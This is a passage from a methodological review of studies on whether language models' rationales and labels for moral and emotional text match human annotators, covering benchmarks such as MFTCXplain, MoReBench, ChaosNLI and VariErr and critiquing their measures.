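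Agreement among models is poor evidence that a rationale is right. For everyday wrongs, the models' overlap with each other is 0.687, almost twice their overlap with people. If a project had used these models as a panel for the toll-booth item, it would have recorded a unanimous reason that two of three people didn't give. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, report that Russo and colleagues (2026) also found models draw on a narrower set of moral values than people and match them much less well on questions that divide people.

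Label agreement doesn't show which model gives more human-like reasons. Claude and Gemini had almost the same label agreement, but the distribution of Gemini's reasons was considerably further from people's. A project that chooses a model on labels alone could pick the one with worse rationales.

### Moral categories in hate speech

MFTCXplain tests moral categorization in 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Annotators decided whether each tweet was hate speech, chose up to three moral categories, and highlighted the words that supported each choice. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini then did the same tasks with three kinds of prompt.

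The best F1 score for detecting hate speech was 0.836. For moral categories, 19 of the 24 combinations of model, language and prompt scored below 0.35. The other five were all in Italian, and the best of them scored 0.440. The moral scores were low even though a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the annotator's categories.

The gap in scores between the two tasks makes moral text look harder than it is. Detecting hate speech takes a yes-or-no answer, while the moral task has ten categories plus "non-moral". The moral score also gives rare categories, such as purity, as much weight as common ones, so a few mistakes on rare categories can lower it sharply.

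Some of the errors may come from the coding rules rather than a failure of moral understanding. For example, annotators labeled the tweet "No one should suffer just because they're different" as harm, but a model could reasonably label it as care or fairness. Its rationale would show whether it had understood the tweet but chosen a different category.

In three of the languages, one person did all the annotation, so nobody knows how well a second person would have scored. Adding annotators doesn't always provide a better reference. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), linguistics students did not reach high agreement on evaluative language in TED talks, including moral judgements of people, and models agreed better with one trained linguist. But without a second trained annotator, a project can't tell whether a disagreement comes from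 the model's mistake or the annotator's habits.

The Portuguese tweets provide the best evidence because two people annotated each one. Their kappa was above 0.6 for every category, and their highlights overlapped by 0.63 on average. The models' moral scores were between 0.23 and 0.32, and their highlights overlapped with the annotators' by 0.10 to 0.34. The annotators had discussed their disagreements before the final measurement, which raised their agreement, so the real difference between annotators and models is probably somewhat smaller.

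Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4o mini's moral score in Italian from 0.384 to 0.440 but lowered it in the other three languages. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the dataset is still useful for testing them.

### When the right code comes from the wrong cue

A model can also match the moral codes people assign to text by reacting to words that often accompany a foundation. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested for this in AMALIA, a nine-billion-parameter model that Portugal funded for European Portuguese. AMALIA had to decide whether each of 748 Reddit comments expressed the authority foundation. The comments were translated from English and came from the corpus that Chochlakis and colleagues drew on for their moral data.

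Mentioning a president or the police isn't enough for this code, nor is disagreeing with a policy. The comment has to take a stance on authority itself. "The new tax will ruin small shops" doesn't qualify, but "The minister is unfit to hold office" does. Pita divided the definition into four yes-or-no questions:

- *D*: Does the text refer to someone in authority or to the social order?
- *A*₁: Does it take a stance on obedience or order?
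- *A*₂: Does it judge a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy?
- *A*₃: Does it take a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values?

The comment expresses the foundation if

(*D* and (*A*₁ or *A*₂)) or *A*₃

Each model first coded the comments with the full definition in one prompt. It then answered the questions separately, and the formula turned its answers into a code. Pita calls the difference between the two methods' F1 scores the "recovery gap".

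| Model | Full definition | Rebuilt from separate answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese instructions | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English instructions | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English instructions | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

By the usual measure, AMALIA is only slightly worse than models many times its size. Pita concludes from the gap that the theory can account for only about half of AMALIA's performance, and that the rest probably comes from surface cues. GPT-OSS-120B shows almost no gap on the same comments, so neither the translation nor the definition can be the main cause.

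The gap might instead exist because a small model is bad at answering narrow questions. Human coders found authority in about half of the comments, but AMALIA answered yes to *D*, the easiest question, for only 18% of those in the main test. If it can't recognise a reference to authority when asked directly, its separate answers are a poor guide to how it used the full definition. The low rebuilt score would then not be evidence about the cues behind its original codes.

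AMALIA's errors are more direct evidence. It found authority in 46 comments of the main test where all the human annotators had found none. A panel of Claude models traced 36 of these errors to surface cues: general moral outrage in 14, the presence of an authority figure in 10, talk of equality in 8, and no identifiable signal in 4. The panel considered the other 10 defensible. Its two readers were copies of one model, one instructed to be charitable and the other sceptical. They agreed on 63% of the texts, and a third copy settled the rest. Of the 25 errors on which the two readers agreed, they attributed 88% to surface cues. People should still check a sample, since the panel may share some of AMALIA's biases.

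In the pilot, AMALIA also missed two cases of parental or informal authority, where the text had no institutional words to signal it. This resembles missing an emotion that a text never names. In 54% of the texts the panel examined, the text at best partly supported the evidence AMALIA quoted, and some of that evidence was misquoted or absent. Any project that collects highlights from a model should use software to check that the quoted words occur in the text.

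Authority was also difficult for human annotators, who were unanimous on only 57 of the 374 comments with that code. Anyone using the original Reddit corpus should also remove its duplicate rows, which inflated the number of authority codes from 663 to 1,063.

### The case that models know what matters

In these studies, models choose a category or apply a definition. A model that does badly at this might still understand the moral considerations, and could show it better in its own words. *MoReBench* (2025) makes it possible to test this. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria that a good analysis should meet or avoid. A typical criterion is that the analysis mentions a particular consequence or weighs two obligations against each other. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a model judged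 which criteria each analysis met.

Fourteen reasoning models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7% of those for identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those for weighing them. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such scores underestimate the models, because nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. They therefore had the models write criteria for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. A judge model then checked whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's list. The table compares the results with the same models' scores for their ordinary analyses of the same 100 dilemmas.

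| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list (%) | Score of its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the points, far more than one would expect from their analyses. Zhu and Lazar also fairly criticize the wording of the philosophers' criteria. One criterion required an analysis to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was a "suitable and humane" home for a large dog. GPT-5.4's analysis failed this criterion but met a simpler one about the dog's welfare on campus. Zhu and Lazar paired philosophers' criteria with similar ones written by models and applied both to the same analyses, which met 81.4% of the philosophers'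 versions and 89.4% of the models'.

Low scores don't necessarily mean poor reasoning. Zhu and Lazar note that without human analyses for comparison, nobody can tell how good a given score is. MoReBench includes a small comparison in which experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. Those meant to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so even a careful human analysis evidently misses many of the criteria.

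### Testing the 89%

The new measure may be too easy, since small models did almost as well on it as leading ones. A three-billion-parameter model covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, and an eight-billion-parameter one beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the leading models scored 15 points higher on ordinary analyses but only 3 points higher on coverage. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the moral knowledge.

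Each list has 20 or more criteria, and a point needs to match only one of them. The judge was also told to accept a point even if the list phrased it as a failure or a bad outcome. A list that mentions everyone affected, long-term consequences, honesty and possible compromises would match many points about almost any dilemma.

A simple control, which Zhu and Lazar do not report, would show how much of the 89% score is generic. The judge could compare the philosophers' points for one dilemma with a list the model wrote for another. The score would be impressive if the unrelated list covered 20% of the points, but if it covered 75%, most of the score would come from considerations that apply to almost any dilemma.

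When the criteria were compared by similarity of meaning, without a judge, 46.5% of the philosophers' points across 500 dilemmas had no close match. Similarity scores miss some paraphrases, so the true coverage is probably higher than the remaining 53.5%, but it could still be well below 89%.

The points that only one side raised also suggest that models tend to make generic points. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only models made and 2,542 that only philosophers made, partly because GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers about 23. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 21% of the philosophers' extra points. Consequences, harm or benefit accounted for 36% of the philosophers' extra points.

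One dilemma is about a journalist deciding whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher pointed out that the other members may be blameless, and that another journalist might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4 added that the facts were incomplete and that the journalist should consult an editor, which would be good advice for many articles. But it also made a specific point that the philosopher had missed, that the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band could be a source of bias.

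Zhu and Lazar then had models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that GPT-5.4 had judged too narrow, which raised the average score of ordinary analyses from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion required an analysis to mention that a patient who refuses medication leaves the therapist without a clear way forward. The new version requires only that an analysis discuss the practical implications of declining medication. This is fairer, because a good analysis could easily omit the therapist's difficulty, but it is also much easier to meet. After the rewriting, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2.

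A narrow criterion is useful for annotation when the detail it checks for would change people's judgement. The therapist's difficulty probably wouldn't, so a rationale can leave it out. In a story about someone who waits alone, an earlier promise to come might decide people's judgement, but a model could meet a criterion as broad as "considers the effects on the relationship" even if it missed the promise.

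### Knowing a consideration and choosing it

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model can write good criteria and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. Someone who asks for a rationale usually wants the one or two considerations that decide the case. In the toll-booth item, a long list of considerations would probably include both the theft and the relevance of the excuse, and would get credit for containing the right answer. The model would still be wrong if it then gave the theft, rather than the relevance of the excuse, as its main reason.

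A project can test separately whether a model can identify the relevant moral considerations and whether it can pick the main one. The model first reads a text and gives its main reason in one sentence. In a new conversation, it lists every moral consideration that might apply to the same text. Suppose that, for 100 texts, the list includes the annotators' main reason 92 times, but the model gives that reason as its main one 58 times. If those 58 are all among the 92, the model left the reason off its list for 8 texts, and listed it but gave a different main reason for 34. Examples of how annotators choose between reasons might help with the 34, but a person may need to annotate the 8.

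The texts for such a test should avoid moral words. As in the test for emotional cues, each text needs a counterpart, this time with one fact changed so that nobody does anything wrong. These examples are invented.

| Text | Likely main reason | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| He said he would drive her to the clinic. She went by bus. | A broken promise | The night before, she had told him she would rather go alone |
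| I told only my sister that I was pregnant, and asked her to keep it quiet. By dinner, Mum was suggesting names. | A broken confidence | I had told my sister that she could share the news |
| Asked to return a borrowed drill, he says, "No, because you hardly use it." | The excuse is irrelevant to the duty | "No, because you said I could keep it until Friday" |

The test should accept more than one main reason if the annotators gave several. If a rationale gives a different but defensible reason, such as the woman's vulnerability on the way to the clinic, a reviewer should decide whether it counts as a missed cue.

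### Emotion words in moral text

Emotion words can interfere with this test, because models may respond to the feeling a text names instead of the act it describes. Saim and Jiang added short phrases to 4,678 everyday situations on which people's moral views differ. For example, one version of a sentence about buying a dog from a breeder read "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and another began with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change for four of the models, and for four people who rated 100 of the situations.

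| Raters | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The smallest models changed their ratings most, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed theirs. On pairs of reasonable and unreasonable claims about what someone deserves, a negative emotion led Llama 3.1 8B to rate the unreasonable claims higher in 20% of cases, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1. The weakness is serious in small models that run cheaply on a project's own computers, but minor in the stronger models.

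Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the pattern, but they had only four raters, whose average change with a negative emotion ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. The comparison also favoured people, because each rater saw all three versions and could notice that the act was the same, whereas the models rated each version separately.

Not every change is a mistake. Remorse made the models more lenient, perhaps because it shows that the narrator recognises a wrong, which many people would consider relevant. Ignoring emotion altogether would also be an error. Saim and Jiang cite Sachdeva and van Nuenen's 2025 study of everyday moral dilemmas, in which models overlooked emotional cues that people had used to reach their verdicts.

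Saim and Jiang collected ratings without rationales, so their results don't show whether an emotion word also changes the reason a model gives. A project team can check this by adding an emotion word to its own test texts. If the text says that the man who failed to drive her to the clinic "felt cheerful all day", a model may reasonably judge him more harshly, but its rationale should still mention the promise he broke.

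## Using model rationales to train models or estimate human disagreement

A project that uses rationales only to train a model, or to predict how people's labels will divide, can judge them by how accurate the model or the predictions are. For example, a rationale that overlooks a broken promise in the text may still help a classifier choose the right label.

### Training a model to explain before it answers

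Developers often improve a small model by training it on reasoning written by a larger model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this on 18 datasets, including maths problems, textual inference, and sentiment and topic classification. GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 20,000 training examples per dataset, and the researchers kept only the rationales that led to the right answer. They then trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to write a rationale followed by the answer, and another to write only the answer.

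Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. Replacing the rationales with blank placeholders of the same length returned accuracy to about the level of answer-only training, so the harm came from the content of the rationales and not from the extra text.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 cases that the model trained on rationales got wrong and the other model got right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it was off-topic, in 23 it only restated the question, and in 2 the answer didn't follow from it. In a task that involved classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for, one question was about the position Willie Davis played in baseball. The model reasoned that the question was about a position and chose "Entity", but the answer key has "Human Beings". They found that restatements like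 this usually occur in simple tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. Shallow rationales can evidently harm training as well as being unhelpful to readers.

Harder tasks gained more from rationales. With *a* as the accuracy of answer-only training, the fitted line is

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803*a*

(The paper prints a plus sign, but that would mean rationales help on every task.) The break-even point is an accuracy of about 84%. The formula predicts that adding rationales will lower accuracy by five points for a classifier that reaches 90% when trained on labels alone, and raise it by 19 points for one that reaches 60%. This is a rough guide for emotional text, where accuracy is often low because annotators disagree, a problem that more reasoning won't necessarily help with.

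Rationales also affected calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They sorted the results into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in band *m* and *N* is the total. If a model is 90% confident in one band but right only 70% of the time, that band contributes a gap of 20 points. Training on rationales gave a lower error than training on answers alone for 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five where it helped most, the average error was 0.06 instead of 0.51.

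Gains in accuracy and calibration were closely correlated (0.97). This is probably partly arithmetic, because a model that gives the same answer all ten times counts as 100% confident, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Even so, a project that sends its model's least confident labels to a person may benefit from rationales that improve calibration without changing accuracy.

Rationales still harmed performance on some tasks when the researchers used other small models, other prompts, or rationales from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. None of the trained models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about training larger ones.

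### Rationales as extra input for a classifier

A small model can use rationales that another model wrote. In *Leveraging Machine-Generated Rationales to Facilitate Social Meaning Detection in Conversations*, Dutt, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 each line of dialogue with the five lines before it, and had it describe the speaker's intention, the speaker's assumptions, and any information left implicit. They then gave small classifiers both the line and its rationale as input.

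The classifiers had to recognise emotions in the television series *Friends* and in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. They also had to identify how people resist persuasion when someone asks them to donate to charity or haggles with them over a price. The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) without and with all three parts of the rationale.

| Conversations | Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
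|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | Emotion | 40.9 → 46.2 | 26.5 → 45.5 | 39.8 → 43.8 |
| IEMOCAP | Emotion | 40.7 → 40.4 | 35.3 → 39.7 | 42.8 → 44.2 |
| Charity | Resistance | 50.6 → 53.2 | 35.7 → 50.1 | 48.8 → 53.4 |
| Haggling | Resistance | 66.7 → 67.0 | 60.0 → 66.0 | 70.8 → 72.2 |

Rationales helped more when a classifier trained on one set of conversations labelled the other. Across 2,340 experiments, they significantly improved 85.7% of such transfers for emotion and 60.7% for resistance. When the classifier was given no examples from the new set, the figures were 83.3% and 41.7%. Dutt and colleagues suggest that rationales helped more often with emotion because emotions mean the same thing everywhere, or because they are easier to recognise.

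The rationales seem to contribute more than GPT-3.5's predicted label alone. On *Friends*, GPT-3.5 scored only 33.0 when it labelled the lines itself, well below BERT alone, yet adding its rationales to BERT's input still improved BERT's score. But there was no control with rationales taken from other lines, so some of the gain could have come from longer input.

The rationales made some implied emotions explicit. When someone replied "Thanks" to condolences, the rationale mentioned the bereavement, and the classifier correctly chose "sadness". The rationales were worse at conveying scepticism. When asked to donate, one person replied that a link to a charity-rating agency would be more helpful. The correct label was "source derogation", meaning the speaker doubts the charity's credibility. The rationale described the reply as a constructive suggestion, and the classifier chose the wrong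 label. Dutt and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to put things positively.

The classifier also received the original line as input, so the misreading apparently outweighed the evidence in that line. But rationales brought larger than usual gains for this same label when classifiers were transferred to the charity conversations. They may have made open distrust easier to detect and polite distrust harder to detect.

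The quality check would probably not have revealed the problem. Two annotators rated 80 rationales, which averaged 4.6 out of 5 for relevance and 4.8 for factuality. A rationale that calls the reply a suggestion could score well on both, because it is relevant and the reply is literally a suggestion. A project could instead compare the classifier's errors on each label with and without rationales, and drop the rationales for labels where they increase errors.

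### Highlights written by a model and checked by people

*Learning to Explain* used model-made highlights to train a small network that predicts which words people would mark. The network needed examples from two datasets without highlights, one of film-review sentences and one of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The highlights came from a procedure with four steps:

1. Four models highlighted posts from HateXplain, which already has human highlights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to them.
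2. For each new dataset, the researcher collected 30 examples with human highlights and used them to refine the instructions, choosing the best of seven versions.
3. Claude labelled and highlighted the training texts. The researcher kept a text only if Claude's label matched the existing one, then spot-checked the results for incoherent highlights.
4. Two people verified Claude's highlights for 195 film-review sentences and 51 ungrammatical ones from the test sets.

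Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, a study of how to explain a classifier's decisions, used the same procedure.

With the chosen instructions, Claude found 77% of the words that people had highlighted in film reviews, but people had not highlighted 42% of the words it marked. For grammatical errors, it found 92% of the highlighted words, and only 15% of the words it marked were ones people had not highlighted. Grammatical errors are usually confined to a few words, so Claude's accuracy in highlighting irony or broken trust would probably be closer to its accuracy on film reviews, or worse.

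The last two steps leave much untested. The two people were checking existing highlights, so their agreement doesn't show what they would have marked themselves. They also checked only test texts, while the network learned from more than 8,000 others. Because the third step discards every text that Claude mislabels, a checker would never see a sarcastic review that Claude takes literally, and the training set would lose many of the texts whose cues a model misses.

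A better check would have people highlight perhaps 100 texts, including some the model mislabeled, before they see the model's highlights. If their highlights overlap with the model's about as much as with each other's, the model's are probably good enough for training.

One result supports training on model-made highlights. A network trained only on Claude's highlights in texts about films and grammar predicted human highlights in hate speech with an F1 score of 0.47. The best of thirteen existing explanation methods scored 0.40, and random marking scored 0.29. The comparison favoured the network, which could choose how many words to mark, while the other methods had to mark nine per post. When the test measured only how well each method ranked the words, some of the others did slightly better. The comparison also didn't include a network trained on human highlights of the same texts, so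 it doesn't show how much performance drops when Claude's highlights replace human ones.

### Estimating the spread of labels from a few annotators

Rationales can also help predict how a large group would divide over a text when only a few people have labelled it. In textual inference, researchers can test such predictions against ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each pair of sentences. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, used 341 of its pairs that also appear in VariErr, where four annotators explained their labels. Their method works as follows:

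1. A language model reads the two sentences and one possible label, and lists every explanation it can think of for that label. It does this for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction".
2. The researchers look up the labels that the four annotators gave. If two chose "entailment", one "neutral" and one "contradiction", they keep two of the model's explanations for the first label and one for each of the others. They tried keeping the longest explanations and the first ones listed, with similar results.
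3. The model receives the sentences again, together with these labels and explanations, and answers a multiple-choice question about the right label.
4. The researchers record the probability that the model gives to each option, not just its answer. They repeat the question with the options and explanations in different orders and average the results.
5. They compare these probabilities with the shares of the 100 crowdworkers who chose each label.

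For the comparison they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *p* is the crowdworkers' share for a label and *q* the model's probability:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Suppose 60% of people choose the first of the three labels, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model that estimates 50%, 30% and 20% has a divergence of 0.04. One that estimates 90%, 8% and 2% has a divergence of 0.31, because it gives only 10% to the two labels that 40% of people chose.

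| Information in the prompt | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Four annotators' labels and explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| Four annotators' labels, model's explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| One model explanation per label, no human labels | 0.295 | 0.252 |

When paired with the same human labels, the model's explanations worked about as well as the annotators' own. Without human labels, they made Llama's estimates worse than using no explanations, probably because giving one argument for each of the three labels makes the labels look equally likely. Mixtral, the third model, did no better with explanations, whether a model or the annotators wrote them.

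The combination was also better than the four labels alone. GPT-4o with its own explanations put 23% of the probability on the wrong labels, compared with 30% for the annotators' raw shares. This is not surprising, because four people can only produce shares in steps of 25%, which a model can smooth.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small RoBERTa classifier on Llama's estimates and tested it on other ChaosNLI items. Its F1 score was 0.522 with estimates from the sentences alone, 0.616 with human explanations and 0.626 with model explanations. Using five crowdworkers' labels to choose the explanations raised the score to 0.645, close to the 0.653 from training on all 100 labels.

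It is less clear how much the explanations contribute beyond their labels. When the researchers kept the labels but substituted explanations of other sentence pairs, Llama's estimates became clearly worse, so relevance matters. But the irrelevant text could have distracted the model, and the researchers did not test the labels alone. Labels alone might have done nearly as well, so any project that tries the method should include that comparison.

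Explanations don't even have to be convincing for this purpose. One annotator reviewed 1,581 of Llama's explanations for 100 of the pairs and judged whether each gave relevant support for a reasonable label. The rejected explanations led to estimates as good as those from the accepted ones (0.237 to 0.239, compared with 0.240 to 0.241). Chen and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations were more varied. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the model found people's actual reasons.

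The method also depends on how its few annotators happen to read a message. If all four take a sarcastic message at face value, every explanation in the prompt will support the literal reading, and the model will probably underestimate how many people would notice the sarcasm.

### Extracting reasons from a chain of thought

In *Threading the Needle*, some of the same researchers (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later identified three limits of this method. It works less well without human labels. It also requires the model to justify labels that may be indefensible, which encourages made-up reasoning. And because the model explains each label separately, it never compares them.

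Their alternative takes the reasons from a model's chain of thought. In one of their examples, the model has to predict how Ash will feel after failing a test and then redeeming himself by retaking it. DeepSeek R1's chain of thought included reasons for "relieved" (the worry was over), "accomplished" (the effort) and "proud" (the boost to self-esteem), though its final answer was only "accomplished".

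A language model then lists the statements that support or oppose each option. Since it sometimes paraphrases or invents statements, the researchers replace each one with the most similar clause from the original reasoning. Finally, a small model uses these clauses to rank the options, and the researchers compare its ranking with people's.

They prefer rankings because exact shares depend heavily on who the annotators are. For 15 items that appear in four datasets, only 2.2% of comparisons between datasets gave identical shares, but 43.3% gave the same ranking. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings match:

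τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three options form three pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of the second and third options, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the small model.

| Reasons given to the small model | Textual inference | Social situations | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
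| Human explanations | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Supporting clauses from DeepSeek R1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Supporting clauses from QwQ 32B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The extracted clauses helped on all three datasets without any human labels, and nearly always helped more than explanations that models wrote for a given answer. On textual inference, they scored well below human explanations, which came with the annotators' labels. On the other two datasets, the human "explanations" were a few vague comments on difficult items, so their low scores don't show that people reason badly.

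Supporting clauses alone worked better than supporting and opposing clauses together, partly because the models' explanations for rejecting an option were often vague. This vagueness may be a problem for moral text, where the reason an excuse fails can matter more than the reason someone might accept it.

A ranking also shows which reading is more common but not by how much, so a study of disagreement can't use it to tell whether the other reading is rare. If 51% of people choose "relieved" and 49% choose "proud", the ranking is the same as if the split were 95% to 5%.

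### When reasoning makes the estimates worse

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models directly what share of annotators would apply a label. They compared answers given without reasoning, with a plain chain of thought, and with the long reasoning of models trained with verifiable rewards. This training rewards a model when software confirms that its final answer is correct, as in maths or programming. Each reasoning-trained model had a counterpart built on the same base model.

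The 60 setups covered three tasks, five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of asking for the estimate. The tasks were to detect hate speech, to recognise positive, negative or ambiguous emotion in GoEmotions comments, and to judge which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers.

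On 200 contested texts per dataset, the researchers took the average difference between the estimated and actual share of annotators who applied a label. On 1,000 random texts, they correlated the variance of the annotators' answers with the variance implied by the model's estimates, to test whether the model predicted disagreement where it occurred. If a share *p* of annotators applies a label, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when they split evenly. The table gives averages over the five model sizes for prompts without examples.

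| Texts | Error on contested texts: no reasoning | Plain chain of thought | Reasoning-trained | Correlation on random texts: no reasoning | Plain chain of thought | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.374 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.236 |
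| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.331 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

On contested texts, the reasoning-trained models did better than their counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, while a plain chain of thought did better than no reasoning in 70%. Ni and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards makes models worse at predicting human disagreement.

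The table supports a narrower conclusion. The reasoning-trained models had larger errors than plain chain of thought on all five sets of contested texts, but smaller errors than no reasoning on four of them. When the prompt included examples, they did worse than no reasoning on four of the five. On random texts, they were not significantly worse at identifying the texts that people disagree about.

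Estimates near 50% also score well on the contested texts, because between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority on each one. A model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17, which is smaller than any of the average errors in the table. So the larger errors show mainly that reasoning-trained models give more one-sided estimates. That is still a serious fault if a project relies on the estimates to decide which texts need several annotators.

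Ni and colleagues looked for a cause by reading the reasoning for 40 texts on which DeepSeek R1 and its counterpart V3 gave different estimates. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, whereas V3's covered how people with different backgrounds might react. Both models had instructions to consider such differences. Maths and programming problems usually have one right answer, so training on them may lead a model to look for the correct label even when the task is to estimate which labels people chose.

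This explanation is plausible but untested. A model's written reasoning may not show what determined its estimate, and the researchers chose texts on which the two models differed. Forcing the models to reason longer rarely made a significant difference, which suggests they weren't simply stopping too early. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Threading the Needle* used R1 with good results, but this is not necessarily a contradiction. R1's reasoning can contain an argument for every option even if R1 then gives most of them too little weight. Using a separate model to read the arguments avoids relying on R1's conclusion.

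Training on human labels still worked best for emotions. DeBERTa, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of annotated comments, reached correlations of 0.34, 0.53 and 0.29 for positive, negative and ambiguous emotion, compared with 0.27, 0.44 and 0.18 for the best language model. The small RoBERTa model had a similar advantage in the study of emotion label distributions described earlier.

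### Imitating individual annotators

Estimates of a group's labels don't show which person would give which reason. Two studies from 2026 try to predict this for the four VariErr annotators. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, first checked whether the annotators had recognisable habits. A classifier given a single label and explanation identified the annotator 57% of the time at best, compared with 25% by guessing. When given the average of 50 label-explanation pairs, it was right 96% of the time. This suggests that the annotators do have recognisable habits, but that a single explanation depends mostly on the text it explains.

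The researchers then trained a separate version of a small model on each annotator's labels and explanations. Next, they trained each version to favour its annotator's explanation of a text over another annotator's explanation of the same label. Both explanations are valid, so the model learns what is typical of the annotator rather than what is correct.

After this training, Qwen3-4B's label accuracy was 63%, up from 47% with no information about the annotator. To test the explanations, another model read each imitation and chose which of the four annotators' real answers it most resembled. It picked the intended annotator 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a second dataset, where four people rated and explained how closely two sentences paraphrase each other, this figure was 56%.

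An imitation can match a person's habit but miss the reason. In one example, an annotator who often points to missing information read "I guess history repeats itself, Jane" and had to judge the statement that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator objected that nothing specifies *what* shows that history repeats itself. The imitation also cited missing information, but the missing information was what the speaker truly thinks.

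Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, gave a model each annotator's identity, age, gender, nationality and education. They report that adding explanations raised the F1 score for predicting labels from 70.5 to 93.9. This gain is hard to attribute to the explanations. In the better of the two versions, the label classifier stayed fixed while the model learned to explain, so the explanations can't have improved the classifier's predictions. In the other version, the training prompts contained the annotators' actual labels. The baseline also came from an earlier paper.

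The model-written explanations were only moderately close to the annotators' own, with a ROUGE-L of about 24 out of 100 and a similarity in meaning of 51 to 53. The test set had 50 items. The annotators were three Chinese master's students and one German postdoctoral researcher, so the study can't separate the effect of nationality or education from one person's habits.

A larger pool of annotators might make imitation harder, because more of them would resemble one another. It would also require more training and data, since the method in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* trains a separate version of the model for each person on hundreds of that person's explanations. A shared model that received only the annotator's identity was much worse at distinguishing the four people. Neither study tested a method for a new annotator who has explained only a few texts.
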